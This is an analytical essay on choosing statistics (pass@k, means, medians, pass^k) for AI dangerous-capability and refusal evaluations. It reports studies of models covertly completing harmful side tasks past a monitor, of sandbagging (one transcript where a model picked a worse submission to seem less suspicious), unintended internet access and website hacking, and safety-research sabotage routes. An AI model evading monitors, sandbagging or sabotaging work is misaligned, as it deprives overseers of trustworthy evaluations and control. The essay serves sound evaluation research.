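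*Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a study of repeated sampling, had a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, attempt problems from the MATH benchmark up to 10,000 times each. The share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% at 100 attempts to 98.44% at 10,000. But when the final answer was chosen by majority voting or by a second model that scored the candidates, the largest gain over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%, because both methods often failed to select a correct answer that was among the candidates.

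Many verifiers are imperfect rather than absent. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) points out that software tests and model judges approve some wrong answers, and that extra attempts do nothing to separate these from the right ones. Suppose a misuser keeps generating answers until a checker approves one. If a share p of answers are correct, and the checker approves all of those and a share f of the wrong ones, the chance that the approved answer is correct is:

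p / (p + (1 − p)f)

This formula does not depend on the number of attempts. If a model is right 5% of the time and the checker approves 10% of wrong answers, the misuser has a 34% chance of ending up with a correct answer. If the checker approves only 1% of wrong answers, the chance is 84%. A tester who grades with a perfect answer key would report a pass@100 of 99.4% in both cases.

The premise that a misuser can recognise success holds better for software exploits than for most harmful tasks, because an exploit either opens the target system or doesn't. A person with instructions for growing a dangerous pathogen might need a laboratory and weeks of work to find out whether the instructions are right, and anyone able to spot the mistakes on paper would need less help. For tasks like this, pass@k with a perfect grader overstates the danger. The size of the overstatement depends on the misuser's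 means of checking, which may include another AI model, so testers should examine those means before assuming that extra attempts are worthless.

Honest users also have trouble telling which output is good. *CIPHER* (2026), a test of whether language models write secure cryptographic code, rejects pass@k because developers cannot reliably tell which programs are secure without expert review. A model that writes one secure program in ten tries is of little use to a developer who can't identify the secure one.

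### When the first failure is final

Some harmful acts can be tried only once, because a failed attempt may alert the police or use up something the misuser cannot replace. The chance of success on a single attempt is then what matters, whereas pass@10 measures the chance of at least one success in ten attempts, which the misuser will not get.

Most real cases lie in between, since each failure brings some chance of discovery. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure stops the misuser for good with probability d, the chance of succeeding before being stopped is p / (p + (1 − p)d). This is the formula for an imperfect checker with d in place of f. With a 5% success rate per attempt, the chance is 5% if discovery after a failure is certain, 34% if the risk of discovery is 10%, and 84% if it is 1%. A misuser who can practise on a private copy of the target faces almost no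 risk from failures during practice, so pass@k is again the better guide.

Anthropic's own safety case now depends heavily on the difference between one chance and many. Anthropic writes that Mythos Preview may be capable of every task in its risk scenarios if it has enough computing time, no monitoring and "the ability to fail and iterate". The company therefore asks whether the model could act covertly and without iteration, rather than arguing that it lacks the technical skill. One test, SHADE-Arena, requires a model to complete a harmful side task during ordinary work without a monitor noticing. Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time when it reasoned at length, compared with about zero for earlier models. A pass@100 calculated from that rate would be close to 100%, but it would be the wrong figure for a model that loses its access once it is caught.

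An average over all tasks may still understate the risk, since a careful actor would act only when it expected to succeed. Anthropic also told the model to attempt the side task only when confident of success. With the most effective prompt, the model attempted only one SHADE-Arena task and succeeded without detection about 35% of the time. The same prompt lowered the success rate per attempt on a second test. One task is weak evidence that the model can pick good opportunities, but the relevant success rate is still that of the attempts an actor would choose to make.

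Repeated attempts help the defender when a monitor is watching. If the monitor catches each attempt with probability 10%, it has an 88% chance of catching at least one of 20. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 relies on an argument of this kind. Zvi Mowshowitz's summary, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, is that a model would have to think about a harmful act so much that it would get caught at least once. Mowshowitz is sceptical, partly because Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during evaluations and hacked real websites in three incidents, which the company discovered only in a later review. The example shows that evaluators need to measure the probability of detection as carefully as the probability of success, though it doesn't refute the argument.

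### Harms that need many successes in a row

A harmful project may consist of many steps that all have to work. If a project has 20 steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, the whole project succeeds only 12% of the time. Pass^k uses the same multiplication, and Brooker recommends it for work with several steps. Here a mean overstates the danger, because a reader who sees 90% on the individual steps could easily conclude that the model can carry out the project.

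The answer changes again if the misuser can repeat individual steps. With three tries at each step and a reliable way to recognise success, the chance of completing a step rises from 90% to 99.9%, and the chance of completing all 20 from 12% to 98%. If the misuser can only restart the whole project, ten tries give a 73% chance of at least one success. A tester therefore needs to know where in the project retries are possible.

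Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on Claude Opus 4 makes the need for reliability an explicit part of its safety argument. Its tests gave strong reassurance about harms that require long, highly reliable execution while avoiding detection, but less about harms that could result from a one-off action. The report considers nine routes to catastrophe and grades most of them by how often the model would have to misbehave and how difficult the hardest actions would be:

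| Route to harm | How often the model must misbehave | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Leaking the developer's secrets | Low | Low |
| Targeted sabotage of safety research | Low | High |
| Running itself secretly inside the company | Moderate | High |
| Doing safety research badly on purpose | High | Low |

Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks that took more than tens of minutes of independent work. This was evidence against the difficult routes, where a model that often makes errors would probably be detected. It was not evidence against leaks, which need little skill and perhaps only one act, and which Anthropic was least able to rule out. Two models with the same mean could differ greatly on the difficult routes if one were consistent and the other erratic.

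Reliability also depends on elicitation, so pass^k measured with a basic scaffold can be too low, just as pass@k can. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, suggests in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that very expensive scaffolding could have made Opus 4 reliable at many software tasks that take at least an hour. Its example is taking 1,000 samples and using the most common answer, which works without a verifier if the right answer comes up more often than any single wrong one. METR did not think this changed the conclusion about sabotage, because such scaffolding is costly and impractical, and hour-long software tasks are probably far easier than the projects in question.

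### Harms that add up

The behaviour argument assumes that one failure can matter a great deal. Many failures do modest harm, and the total depends on how many there are. In this case the mean is the right figure, because:

expected number of failures = number of uses × mean failure rate

This equation holds even if some requests are much riskier than others and failures tend to occur together, as long as the mean comes from the mix of requests people really make. A model that gives bad medical advice in 0.01% of ten million conversations will do so about 1,000 times. At a rate of 0.1%, it would do so about 10,000 times. The chance of at least one failure is practically 100% in both cases, so a tester who reported only that chance would hide a tenfold difference in harm.

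*CIPHER* counts a program as unsafe if it has at least one vulnerability, because an attacker needs only one way in, and then reports the mean share of unsafe programs. Reporting the mean is sensible because a vulnerability in one program does not usually make the others insecure, so the number of insecure programs that reach users grows in proportion to the mean. But if all the programs guarded the same system, one insecure program could be enough to let an attacker in, and the operator would want to know the chance that every program was secure.

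One route to catastrophe in Anthropic's pilot report is deliberately poor work on safety research, where harm adds up over acts as small as writing slow code or pursuing an unpromising idea. To cause a catastrophe, a model would probably have to do this very often while keeping its work no worse than people expected. Anthropic thought Opus 4 was unlikely to more than triple the time needed for a given experiment this way, because people took part in all the critical work. An average over many tasks would be much better evidence about this risk than a single instance of poor work.

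The mean is useful even when a single failure would be catastrophic. The chance of at least one failure cannot exceed the expected number of failures, whether or not the attempts are independent. If a model has a mean failure rate of one in a billion and people will use it a million times, the chance of any failure is at most one in a thousand. A mean misleads readers when it is reported without the number of uses.

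### Refusals, sandbagging and upper bounds

A refusal normally counts as a safe response in a behaviour test and as a failed attempt in a capability test. This makes a capability score too low, since a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. If a model refuses 60% of the time and succeeds in half of its remaining attempts, it scores 20% rather than 50%. Repeating the test helps if the model refuses only on some attempts. If it always refuses a certain task, its pass@k on that task is zero for every k, even though a misuser might find wording that the model accepts.

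Testers can check for this with a version of the model trained to refuse less. Anthropic did so for Mythos Preview on SHADE-Arena and found that this version did not attempt more side tasks or succeed undetected at a higher rate. Refusals were therefore probably not lowering the score.

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* gives aversion to harmful tasks as one of several reasons why a model might do worse in a test than in real use. Another is sandbagging, when a model deliberately performs badly to appear safer. The essay defines a capability evaluation as one meant to produce an upper bound on how badly particular models could score on some measure of risk in a particular deployment. Testers choose the measure, such as the number of backdoors a model inserts into a company's code per month, and build a similar but more convenient task. They then bring out the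 model's best performance on that task and use it to estimate a bound on the original risk.

Redwood distinguishes two kinds of elicitation that such a bound may need. One is human-bounding elicitation, which sets an upper bound on what human adversaries could achieve by prompting, training or equipping the model. A red team plays the part of the attackers, and the bound is sound if the team is at least as capable as they are. For example, 100 full-time contractors would probably have more skill and labour than the likely pool of lone terrorists. The comparison has to include the number of attempts, because a red team that tries a task ten times doesn't bound what someone could achieve in 1,000 tries.

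Generalization-bounding elicitation sets an upper bound on what the model itself might do if something in real use brings out dangerous behaviour that the tests did not. More attempts may not help here, because a model that sandbags, performing badly whenever it recognises a test, will do so on every attempt. The formula for pass@k assumes that attempts in the test resemble those in the world, and sandbagging breaks that assumption. Redwood suggests training the model on the dangerous task itself, in the hope of removing the underperformance. Developers can check this method by building models that underperform on purpose and seeing whether training recovers their hidden ability.

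Barnett and Thiergart are more pessimistic and argue that current methods cannot establish upper bounds on capabilities. The disagreement over misuse is fairly small. They accept that evaluators could in principle assess the risk if they were better than attackers at eliciting dangerous work from the model, but think present evaluations fall short. They also warn that attackers are on nearly equal terms with evaluators once a model's weights are public. Redwood's bound also depends on a comparison with particular adversaries, and it applies only to a fixed deployment, so testers have to repeat the work as tools improve.

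The disagreement is greater over models that act on their own. Barnett and Thiergart think that a misaligned model might use abilities that no evaluator had found. Redwood treats the success of elicitation as an empirical question, and judged in its essay that models at the time were not capable of targeted sandbagging. That judgement now looks less secure, because Anthropic's review of Mythos Preview's behaviour found one transcript in which the model chose a worse-scoring submission to make its result look less suspicious. Anthropic thinks it unlikely that sandbagging distorted the scores, and one transcript doesn't show that it did, but a high k would not have ruled it out.

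### When the claim is that a model is dangerous

A researcher who wants to show that a model is dangerous has the opposite incentive from a developer, because a high pass@k makes the researcher's claim look stronger. Suppose a model completes a harmful task once in 2,000 attempts. A misuser who can make only ten attempts has a 0.5% chance of success, but the model's pass@10,000 is 99.3%, which sounds alarming.

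One genuine success shows that the model can do the task at all. To show that an ordinary misuser could get the same result, the researcher also has to give a realistic number of attempts and explain how the misuser would recognise the one that worked.

*Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (2025) tested attacks on customer-service agents that must follow company rules. The researchers ran each attack four times and used pass@k to measure the chance that at least one of k tries would succeed. Pass@k suits the claim that a persistent customer can get round the rules, because a customer can often call again and will know whether the refund arrived. A claim that the agents usually break their rules would need the mean instead.

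### Choosing the statistic

These cases show that capability claims should not always rest on the best result, nor behaviour claims on the worst. The choice of statistic should depend on the claim and on how attempts occur in the world. Where nobody knows how they will occur, evaluators should use the statistic least favourable to the claim. Unless there is evidence otherwise, a tester who says that a model cannot write a working exploit should assume that the misuser can retry and recognise success, while a researcher who says that the same model puts exploits within anyone's reach should assume a single attempt with no way to verify success.

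The rule needs a limit on the number of attempts, because any event that can happen becomes almost certain if people try often enough. For misuse, the limit might come from the cost of attempts or from the number of requests an account can make before the developer notices. For ordinary behaviour, it might be the number of uses the developer expects before replacing the model.

If the developer doesn't have even a rough limit, it can work out how many attempts the claim would hold for. For example, if a model completes a dangerous task in 0.1% of independent attempts, the chance of at least one success stays below 10% for up to 105 attempts. The developer can then publish that number so readers can judge whether a misuser could make more attempts.

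## Best-of-k results in dangerous-capability evaluations

Google DeepMind raised a model's published score for AI research ability from about 0.15 to about 0.72 by recalculating it to allow several attempts at each task instead of one, according to AI Lab Watch's 2025 critique *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. The score came from DeepMind's only evaluation of AI research ability at the time.

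### What DeepMind recalculated

DeepMind used RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning problems that take a human expert several hours each, such as making a training program run faster without changing its result. A score of 0 matches the weak solution the model starts with, and a score of 1 matches a good solution by the problem's author. DeepMind left out two problems that needed internet access.

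For Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepMind assumed that an agent had 32 hours to spend on each problem and could divide them into 43 runs of 45 minutes or 16 runs of two hours. It made 64 of the short runs and 24 of the long ones, drew many random samples of 43 short runs or 16 long ones, and took the highest score in each sample. These scores estimate the best score an agent would get in 32 hours, which can be far above its mean. For example, an agent that scores 0 in 80% of its runs and 0.75 in the rest has a mean of 0.15, but its best score in 43 runs will almost certainly be 0.75.

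As an exception, DeepMind used the mean for a problem in which the agent cannot see its own score. Such an agent doesn't know which of its runs went best, so it cannot choose the best one to submit.

The method probably still slightly understates the best of 43. Samples of this kind usually allow the same run to be drawn more than once, so the best of the 64 runs appears in only 49% of samples. It would appear in 67% if each sample contained 43 different runs.

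The higher score did not change DeepMind's conclusion. The company had set its alert threshold, the score at which it looks more closely at a risk, above human performance because it expected short, self-contained problems to be especially easy for AI. Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed below the threshold, although its best runs scored between 50% and 125% of the human solutions. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) states that its successor did better but was still well short of the threshold. However, the two scores give very different impressions of how far below the threshold the model was. A model that scores 0.15 has barely improved on the solution it started with, while one that scores 0.72 is most of the way to matching an expert's.

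### Anthropic's one-in-ten rule

Anthropic once planned to count an AI research task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries. It expected that developers could easily raise a 10% success rate much further. AI Lab Watch agrees and adds that people who use a model for research can often try several times or pick the best of several outputs. By 2025, however, both Anthropic and OpenAI were giving their models only one attempt at such tasks.

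Anthropic treats an occasional success as a sign of what the model could do reliably after more work. This inference does not depend on a misuser being able to retry and recognise a success. It is plausible for tasks that a developer can grade automatically, because reinforcement learning needs some successes to reward. It is less convincing when the only success was a fluke.

The rule is a rather noisy test for a 10% success rate. A model with exactly that rate will fail all ten attempts 35% of the time, while a model with a rate of 1% will pass 10% of the time. The rule still gives very different results from single attempts. A model with a 10% success rate on each of 20 tasks would pass about 13 under the one-in-ten rule and about two with one attempt at each.

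### Exploits in Firefox

Developers' reports from 2026 use several statistics, sometimes in the same chapter. One example is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. In one of its cybersecurity tests, the model starts from known crashes in Firefox 147, since fixed, and tries to develop a working exploit in a test environment that lacks some of the browser's defences. Each model made five attempts at each of 50 categories of crash.

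Mythos 5.1, with its safeguards off, produced a full exploit in 245 of the 250 attempts. This is a mean, 98.0%. Anthropic gives only the totals for each model, but they limit how many categories the model can have solved at least once or every time:

| Model | Full exploits in 250 attempts | Mean | Solved at least once in five | Solved all five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 245 | 98.0% | 98–100% | 90–98% |
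| Claude Mythos 5 | 221 | 88.4% | 90–100% | 42–88% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 131 | 52.4% | 54–100% | 0–52% |

The choice hardly matters for Mythos 5.1, which solved all 50 categories at least once, or 49 if its five failures all fell in one category. It could matter a great deal for Opus 5, whose 131 successes could all lie in 27 categories or could cover all 50. If they cover all 50, a misuser who kept trying could exploit any category, but if they lie in 27, Opus 5 would be unable to exploit almost half of the categories in five attempts.

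Anthropic also gives half marks for partial progress, and Opus 5 earned at least half marks in 87.2% of its attempts. It therefore earned at least half marks in at least 44 categories. This makes the higher end of the range more plausible, though it doesn't show that Opus 5 ever fully succeeded in all of those categories.

### Two ways to score ExploitBench

ExploitBench, a public benchmark, tests how far a model can get in exploiting 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Anthropic ran Mythos 5.1 ten times on each vulnerability. In five runs it left the model alone, and in the other five it told the model to keep trying if it stopped early. The model achieved a full exploit in 222 of the 410 runs (54%).

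OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a score of 100% on the same 41 vulnerabilities. OpenAI made five attempts at each and gave full credit if any attempt ended in a full exploit, so the score means that Astra fully exploited every vulnerability at least once. The two companies' percentages measure different things, so they don't show that Astra is almost twice as capable as Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's total means that Mythos 5.1 fully exploited at least 23 of the 41 vulnerabilities at least once in ten runs, and it may have exploited all of them.

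On OpenAI's measure, a model can earn partial credit for a vulnerability it never fully exploits. The benchmark divides progress into 16 steps, and OpenAI counts every step that the model demonstrated in any of the five attempts. If one attempt covers steps 1 to 6 and another covers steps 1 to 4, 7 and 8, the model gets credit for eight steps, whereas taking the best attempt would give it six. Anthropic reports the same kind of measure but uses three randomly chosen attempts, so even scores with the same name may not be comparable.

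Anthropic's reminders to keep trying raised the average number of steps from 11.80 to 12.61. They made attempts longer rather than adding new ones, because the model continued in the same conversation.

A high at-least-once score can also come from memory. OpenAI suspects that Astra's 100% is inflated because the model may have learned about old vulnerabilities in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the vulnerability it was given but exploited another that it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a version of the test with vulnerabilities disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39.0% on it and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%, according to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI describes these results as rates of full exploitation, so the fall from 100% may partly reflect a stricter measure.

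### One attempt or four

OpenAI reports two statistics for SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a compiled program does without seeing its source code. The benchmark has 262 challenges built from 19 private programs. An attempt succeeds only if it meets all six of a challenge's objectives.

| Model | One attempt | Four attempts | Share of first-attempt failures recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
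| GPT-6 Astra | 88.0% | 99.2% | 93% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.9% | 68.7% | 29% |

The announcement gives all four figures, and the system card confirms those for four attempts. The last column is calculated from these figures. Astra would fail 12.0% of challenges on a single attempt, and three more attempts lower that by 11.2 points, to 0.8%.

OpenAI's four-attempt score of 99.2% must come from taking the best of four attempts at each challenge, as the announcement's wording ("within four attempts") suggests. The card describes the score as the maximum accuracy of any of four trials, which could also mean the best of four runs of the whole suite. But with 262 challenges and a mean of 88%, the standard deviation between suite runs is at most 2.0 points, so the best of four runs should score only about 90%.

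Both models gained about 12 points, but for different reasons. Astra had little room to improve and solved all but two challenges within four attempts, while Sol had much more room but failed 82 challenges all four times. If Sol had had a 55.9% chance of solving each challenge, four attempts would have raised its score to 96%, so it must have been almost certain to fail many of them. More attempts would have helped a person with only Sol relatively little, and a tester could not have known this from the single-attempt score.

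OpenAI also reports the tokens used across all four attempts, and Astra needed about a quarter as many as Sol. Token counts are useful to publish with pass@k because the cost of each attempt limits how many a misuser can make.

### Where the choice matters most

The effect of extra attempts depends on the success rate. This table shows pass@k when every task has the same rate:

| One attempt | Four attempts | Ten attempts |
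|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| 1% | 3.9% | 9.6% |
| 10% | 34.4% | 65.1% |
| 50% | 93.8% | 99.9% |
| 99% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

Extra attempts add the most percentage points when the single-attempt success rate is 1 − k^(−1/(k−1)), which is 37% for four attempts, 23% for ten and 4.5% for a hundred. The gain is small near 100% because there are almost no failures to recover, and small near zero because each new attempt has little chance of success. A rate that seems negligible to someone planning four attempts can therefore be where the choice of statistic matters most to someone planning a hundred.

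For a severe harm, the proportional increase in the success rate may matter more than the increase in percentage points, and when the rate is low, ten attempts can make a success almost ten times as likely. In Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test, for example, Mythos 5.1 earned the top mark on 17 of roughly 830 starting points in open-source software, or about 2%. With ten attempts at each, the figure would stay at 2% if the model always succeeded on those 17 and never on the others, but would rise to about 19% if its chance of success were the same at every starting point.

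### Averages beside counts of success

Irregular, a security company that tests models for their developers, also evaluated GPT-6 Astra. Its report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, gives an average success rate for some results and the number of challenges "solved at least once" for others. On Irregular's suite of short, well-defined challenges, Astra solved 20 of 22 at least once, but its average success rate in evasion, one of the suite's three areas, was only 52%. It averaged 100% in the other two areas, so both unsolved challenges must be in evasion. GPT-5.6 Sol did almost as well as Astra in evasion, averaging 51%.

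On ten long attack scenarios, Astra succeeded in 59% of attempts on average and solved nine scenarios at least once. Sol averaged 27% and, according to OpenAI's summary, solved six. Averaging only over the scenarios each model solved at least once gives about 66% for Astra and 45% for Sol. Astra could solve more scenarios than Sol, and it also seems to have been more reliable on those it could solve. Neither the overall average nor the number of scenarios solved would have shown both differences on its own. Irregular does not say how many attempts it made at each scenario, so readers cannot tell whether "at least once" means once in three attempts or once in 50.

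In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, averages scores on short hacking challenges over five runs for recent models and ten for older ones. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also used The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average.

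Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts and averaged about 22 steps overall, so the other seven attempts averaged about 18. That is only slightly more than the average of 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from its three complete attempts. Three successes in ten also give a pass@3 estimate of 71%, so a misuser with three tries would probably take over the simulated network at least once.

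Later tests show how imprecise a count out of ten can be. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 finished the network attack in two of ten attempts. AISI then tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed both of AISI's attack simulations for the first time. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that this version finished the network attack in six of ten attempts and an attack on a simulated industrial control system in three of ten. It also gives GPT-5.5's count on the network attack as three of ten, not two. The newer Mythos Preview may well be better, but the rise from the earlier version's three to six is weak evidence of it. A model with a true success rate of 40% would finish three times or fewer in 38% of sets of ten attempts, and six times or more in 17%.

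### Median scores for influence campaigns

Anthropic reports a median score for its test of influence campaigns, in which a model runs a campaign of several weeks on simulated social media, either to discourage people from voting for a candidate or to inflame divisions within a country. Anthropic used a version of Mythos 5.1 with less training to refuse, because the normal version declines these tasks. It ran each scenario eight times at each of three difficulty levels, and the reported median is for the hardest level.

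| Model | Voter suppression (of 32) | Domestic polarisation (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |

Mythos 5.1's median score over eight attempts at voter suppression was 29.5 out of 32, so at least four attempts scored 29.5 or more, and the best could have been at most 2.5 points above the median. Sonnet 5's median was 18.5, so its best attempt could have scored anything from about 19 to 32. A median is less sensitive to extreme scores than a mean, which is useful if an attempt sometimes crashes. But it also wouldn't reflect one exceptionally successful campaign in eight, which is an important result in a dangerous-capability evaluation.

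The choice of statistic probably did not limit this test. Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its higher risk tier, which covers models that can run deceptive campaigns with almost no human help. Anthropic still called the result inconclusive, because the model scored near the top of the scale and its targets were Claude simulations rather than real people. Reporting the best of eight would have solved neither problem, though it might have been informative for the weaker models, whose scores were well below the maximum.

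### Large k and lucky guesses

Pass@k rises with k on any task a model can sometimes solve, so comparisons are unfair when models get different numbers of attempts. DeepMind counts a cybersecurity challenge as solved if any attempt succeeds. In one set of challenges, it gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 30 to 50 attempts at each challenge and earlier models 10 to 30. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved six of the 12 hard challenges, a clear improvement on its predecessors. Some of the improvement could come from the extra attempts, since a model with a 3% success rate per attempt has a 26% chance of solving a challenge in ten attempts and a 78% chance in 50.

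A high k also makes the score less informative as models improve. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench even at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tested, so the benchmark could not measure any benefit from more effort. This matters little to a developer trying to rule out a capability, because the capability cannot be ruled out once a model scores 100%. The mean remains useful for longer if the developer wants to track progress from one model to the next.

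Guessing is a more serious problem, because it can produce a high pass@k without any capability. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 questions with four answers each and an expert baseline of 80%. A model that guessed at random would score 25% with one attempt per question, but 82% if it got credit for any correct answer in six attempts, which would beat the experts. The misuser would gain nothing from this because they couldn't tell which answer was right.

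The chance that a best-of-k score reflects lucky guessing depends heavily on the question format. In OpenAI's virology test, the model must mark every true statement in a list of four to ten and none of the false ones. With ten statements there are 1,024 possible combinations, so ten random guesses have about a 1% chance of including the right one. Guessing is even less likely to succeed in exploit tests, because the model usually has to retrieve a secret that it could not plausibly guess.

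For ordinary multiple-choice questions, the mean is the better statistic. Google DeepMind asks each of its biology and chemistry questions several times, with the answers in a different order each time, and reports the share correct across all runs. The reordering prevents a model from scoring well merely because it favors a certain answer position.

### Failures that are easy to fix

Pass@k treats every failure as bad luck that another attempt might avoid. Some failures have a cause that someone misusing the model could remove, and METR, in its guidelines on eliciting a model's capabilities, tells testers to look for those causes. The aim is to measure what a model could do after moderate further work, without doing all of that work first.

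METR sorts failures by how easily someone could fix them:

| Type of failure | Example | What the tester should do |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious: a simple fix would work on almost any task | The model refuses, or a bug cuts off its instructions | Fix it and run the task again, repair it and continue, or count the attempt as a success |
| Real: there is no obvious fix | The model misunderstands a difficult technical idea | Try to improve it on practice tasks, then let any failures in the test stand |
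| Tradeoff: the fix would help here but could do harm elsewhere | Careful checking uses up the model's budget | Treat it as spurious, or try to fix it on practice tasks and let any remaining failures stand |

Suppose a model succeeds once in ten attempts, fails six times because of wrong formatting, and fails three times because of wrong reasoning. Its mean success rate is 10%. If the tester corrects the formatting and the model then succeeds at the same rate as in the other four attempts, the mean becomes 25%. If the tester instead counts the six formatting failures as successes, the mean becomes 70%. The 70% figure is the most cautious one to use when claiming that a model is safe, and the easiest to obtain.

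Repeating a test may not make up for a bug that cuts off the instructions, because the bug may affect every attempt. Testers therefore need to read the failed attempts. METR asks them to describe why each one failed, so that an outside reviewer can check whether they classified the failures correctly.

OpenAI treats refusals in its biology tests much as METR recommends, counting them as successes to get a cautious upper estimate. On a 60-question test with an expert baseline of 80%, Astra scored 63.33% before this adjustment and 90.00% after it. Leaving out the refused questions would give about 86%. On another test, which asks how to correct errors in published laboratory procedures, the adjustment raised the score only from 41.36% to 45.37%, still below the threshold of 54%.

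METR also warns testers about tasks on which a model's scores vary widely. It gives the example of a task marked out of ten with scores of 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8. The mean is 3.3, the median 1.5 and the best 9. METR recommends finding out why the scores vary before drawing conclusions, because the instructions may be ambiguous, the software may sometimes crash, or a lucky guess may earn a high mark. The two high scores are a better guide to the model's ability than the four low ones if crashes caused the low scores, but a worse guide if the high scores came from lucky guesses.

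Testers' discretion over which failures to excuse could affect the result, so METR's guidelines allow it to raise a capability score but not lower it. METR had not yet run a full evaluation with the guidelines when it wrote them, and it calls its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses".

### Why pass@k is not a ceiling

Even with a large k and no spurious failures, pass@k measures only one configuration of a model on one set of tasks. More attempts give a better estimate for those tasks, but Milletarì and Kundu point out that they cannot make up for an unrepresentative set of tasks. A hundred attempts at each of Irregular's ten scenarios would be little evidence of how the model would perform on an eleventh that needed a different skill.

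Better tools or further training can raise success rates more than extra attempts would. According to AI Lab Watch, Meta reported low scores on some cybersecurity tests, but when other researchers repeated the tests with better elicitation, the model's score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. The model was still not dangerous, but Meta's tests had not shown that. In another case, Anthropic reported 0.21 for one of its models on part of RE-Bench, where METR had previously obtained 0.51 for the same model. Anthropic said the scores were not directly comparable, but did not explain the difference.

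A larger computing budget can have the same effect. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at its network attack, and Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached that limit. AISI expects that the model would have got further with more tokens. OpenAI likewise calls its evaluations a lower bound, because other prompts, longer attempts, further training or a different scaffold could bring out behaviour that its tests did not.

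GPT-6 Astra is an example of how much results can depend on the set-up. In Irregular's tests, Astra did not successfully attack any fully hardened target. OpenAI's experts gave the model web access and up to 64 subagents, which are copies that work on parts of a task. Astra then took 29 hours to break into a browser that lacked some of its usual protections, and another 12 to adapt the exploit to the official release. It also developed an exploit for a hardened operating system within 12 hours. The targets and conditions differed from Irregular's, so the results do not contradict each other. But a developer would have been wrong to treat Irregular's result as the limit of what Astra could do. OpenAI had both sets of results and placed the model at the highest level of cybersecurity risk in its framework.

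## Mean and worst results in safety-behaviour evaluations

A test of refusals usually tries each harmful request once and reports the share that the model refused. If the model refuses a request nine times out of ten, the test will probably record a refusal and not show that the model sometimes does not refuse. Several recent studies have repeated the same requests many times to find out how common such cases are.

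### The same request twenty times

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent 876 harmful requests to four small open-weight models. Each model answered every request 20 times, five times at each of four temperatures, which gave 70,080 responses. Another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. The last three columns of the table give the share of requests that received more than one kind of label.

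| Model | Mean refusal rate | Mixed labels, 5 attempts at temperature 0 | Mixed labels, 5 attempts at temperature 1 | Mixed labels, all 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 78.5% | 4.9% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.3% | 5.1% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 81.3% | 9.2% | 22.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 92.5% | 12.0% | 18.4% | 27.7% |

Averaged over the four models, 7.8% of requests had mixed labels at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. The mean refusal rate was a poor predictor of consistency. Qwen 3 refused most often but had the largest share of requests with mixed labels over all 20 attempts, while Gemma refused least often and was the most consistent.

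The mean could also mislead someone choosing a temperature. Full compliance was rarest at temperature 1 (3.0% of responses), although behaviour was least consistent there. Larsen suspects that some responses at that temperature were too incoherent to be useful.

Mixed labels are not always a sign of danger. Many of the changes were between refusing and giving partial help. The share of requests with mixed results, 24.9% on average, falls to 17.8% if partial help counts as unsafe and to 11.4% if it counts as safe. The grader also caused some of the changes. Qwen 2.5 had mixed labels on 81 requests at temperature 0, and for at least nine of them the grader gave different labels to identical texts. Stability also varied with the subject of the request. For Llama, 89% of requests about copyrighted material were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 labels agreed, compared with 22% for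 hacking and zero for self-harm.

Even so, a single attempt can easily miss a failure. Across 3,504 pairings of a model with a request, the model fully complied at least once in 454. In about 400 of those 454, or almost nine in ten, it also refused or gave only partial help at least once, so a single attempt could have missed the full compliance. A user who asked again would often succeed quickly, since in half of the 454 cases the expected number of attempts before the first full compliance was two or fewer.

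Larsen also calculated how often a single attempt gives the wrong label, taking the most common of the 20 labels as correct. For Llama, the rate was 7.5% of requests. With the temperature fixed and the most common of five labels taken as correct, the rate was 1.3% at temperature 0 and 9.7% at temperature 1. This is a lenient standard for a claim that a model behaves dependably. If a model refuses a request 12 times and complies eight times, refusal is the most common label, so a single attempt that produces a refusal counts as correct.

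### Three attempts and a hundred

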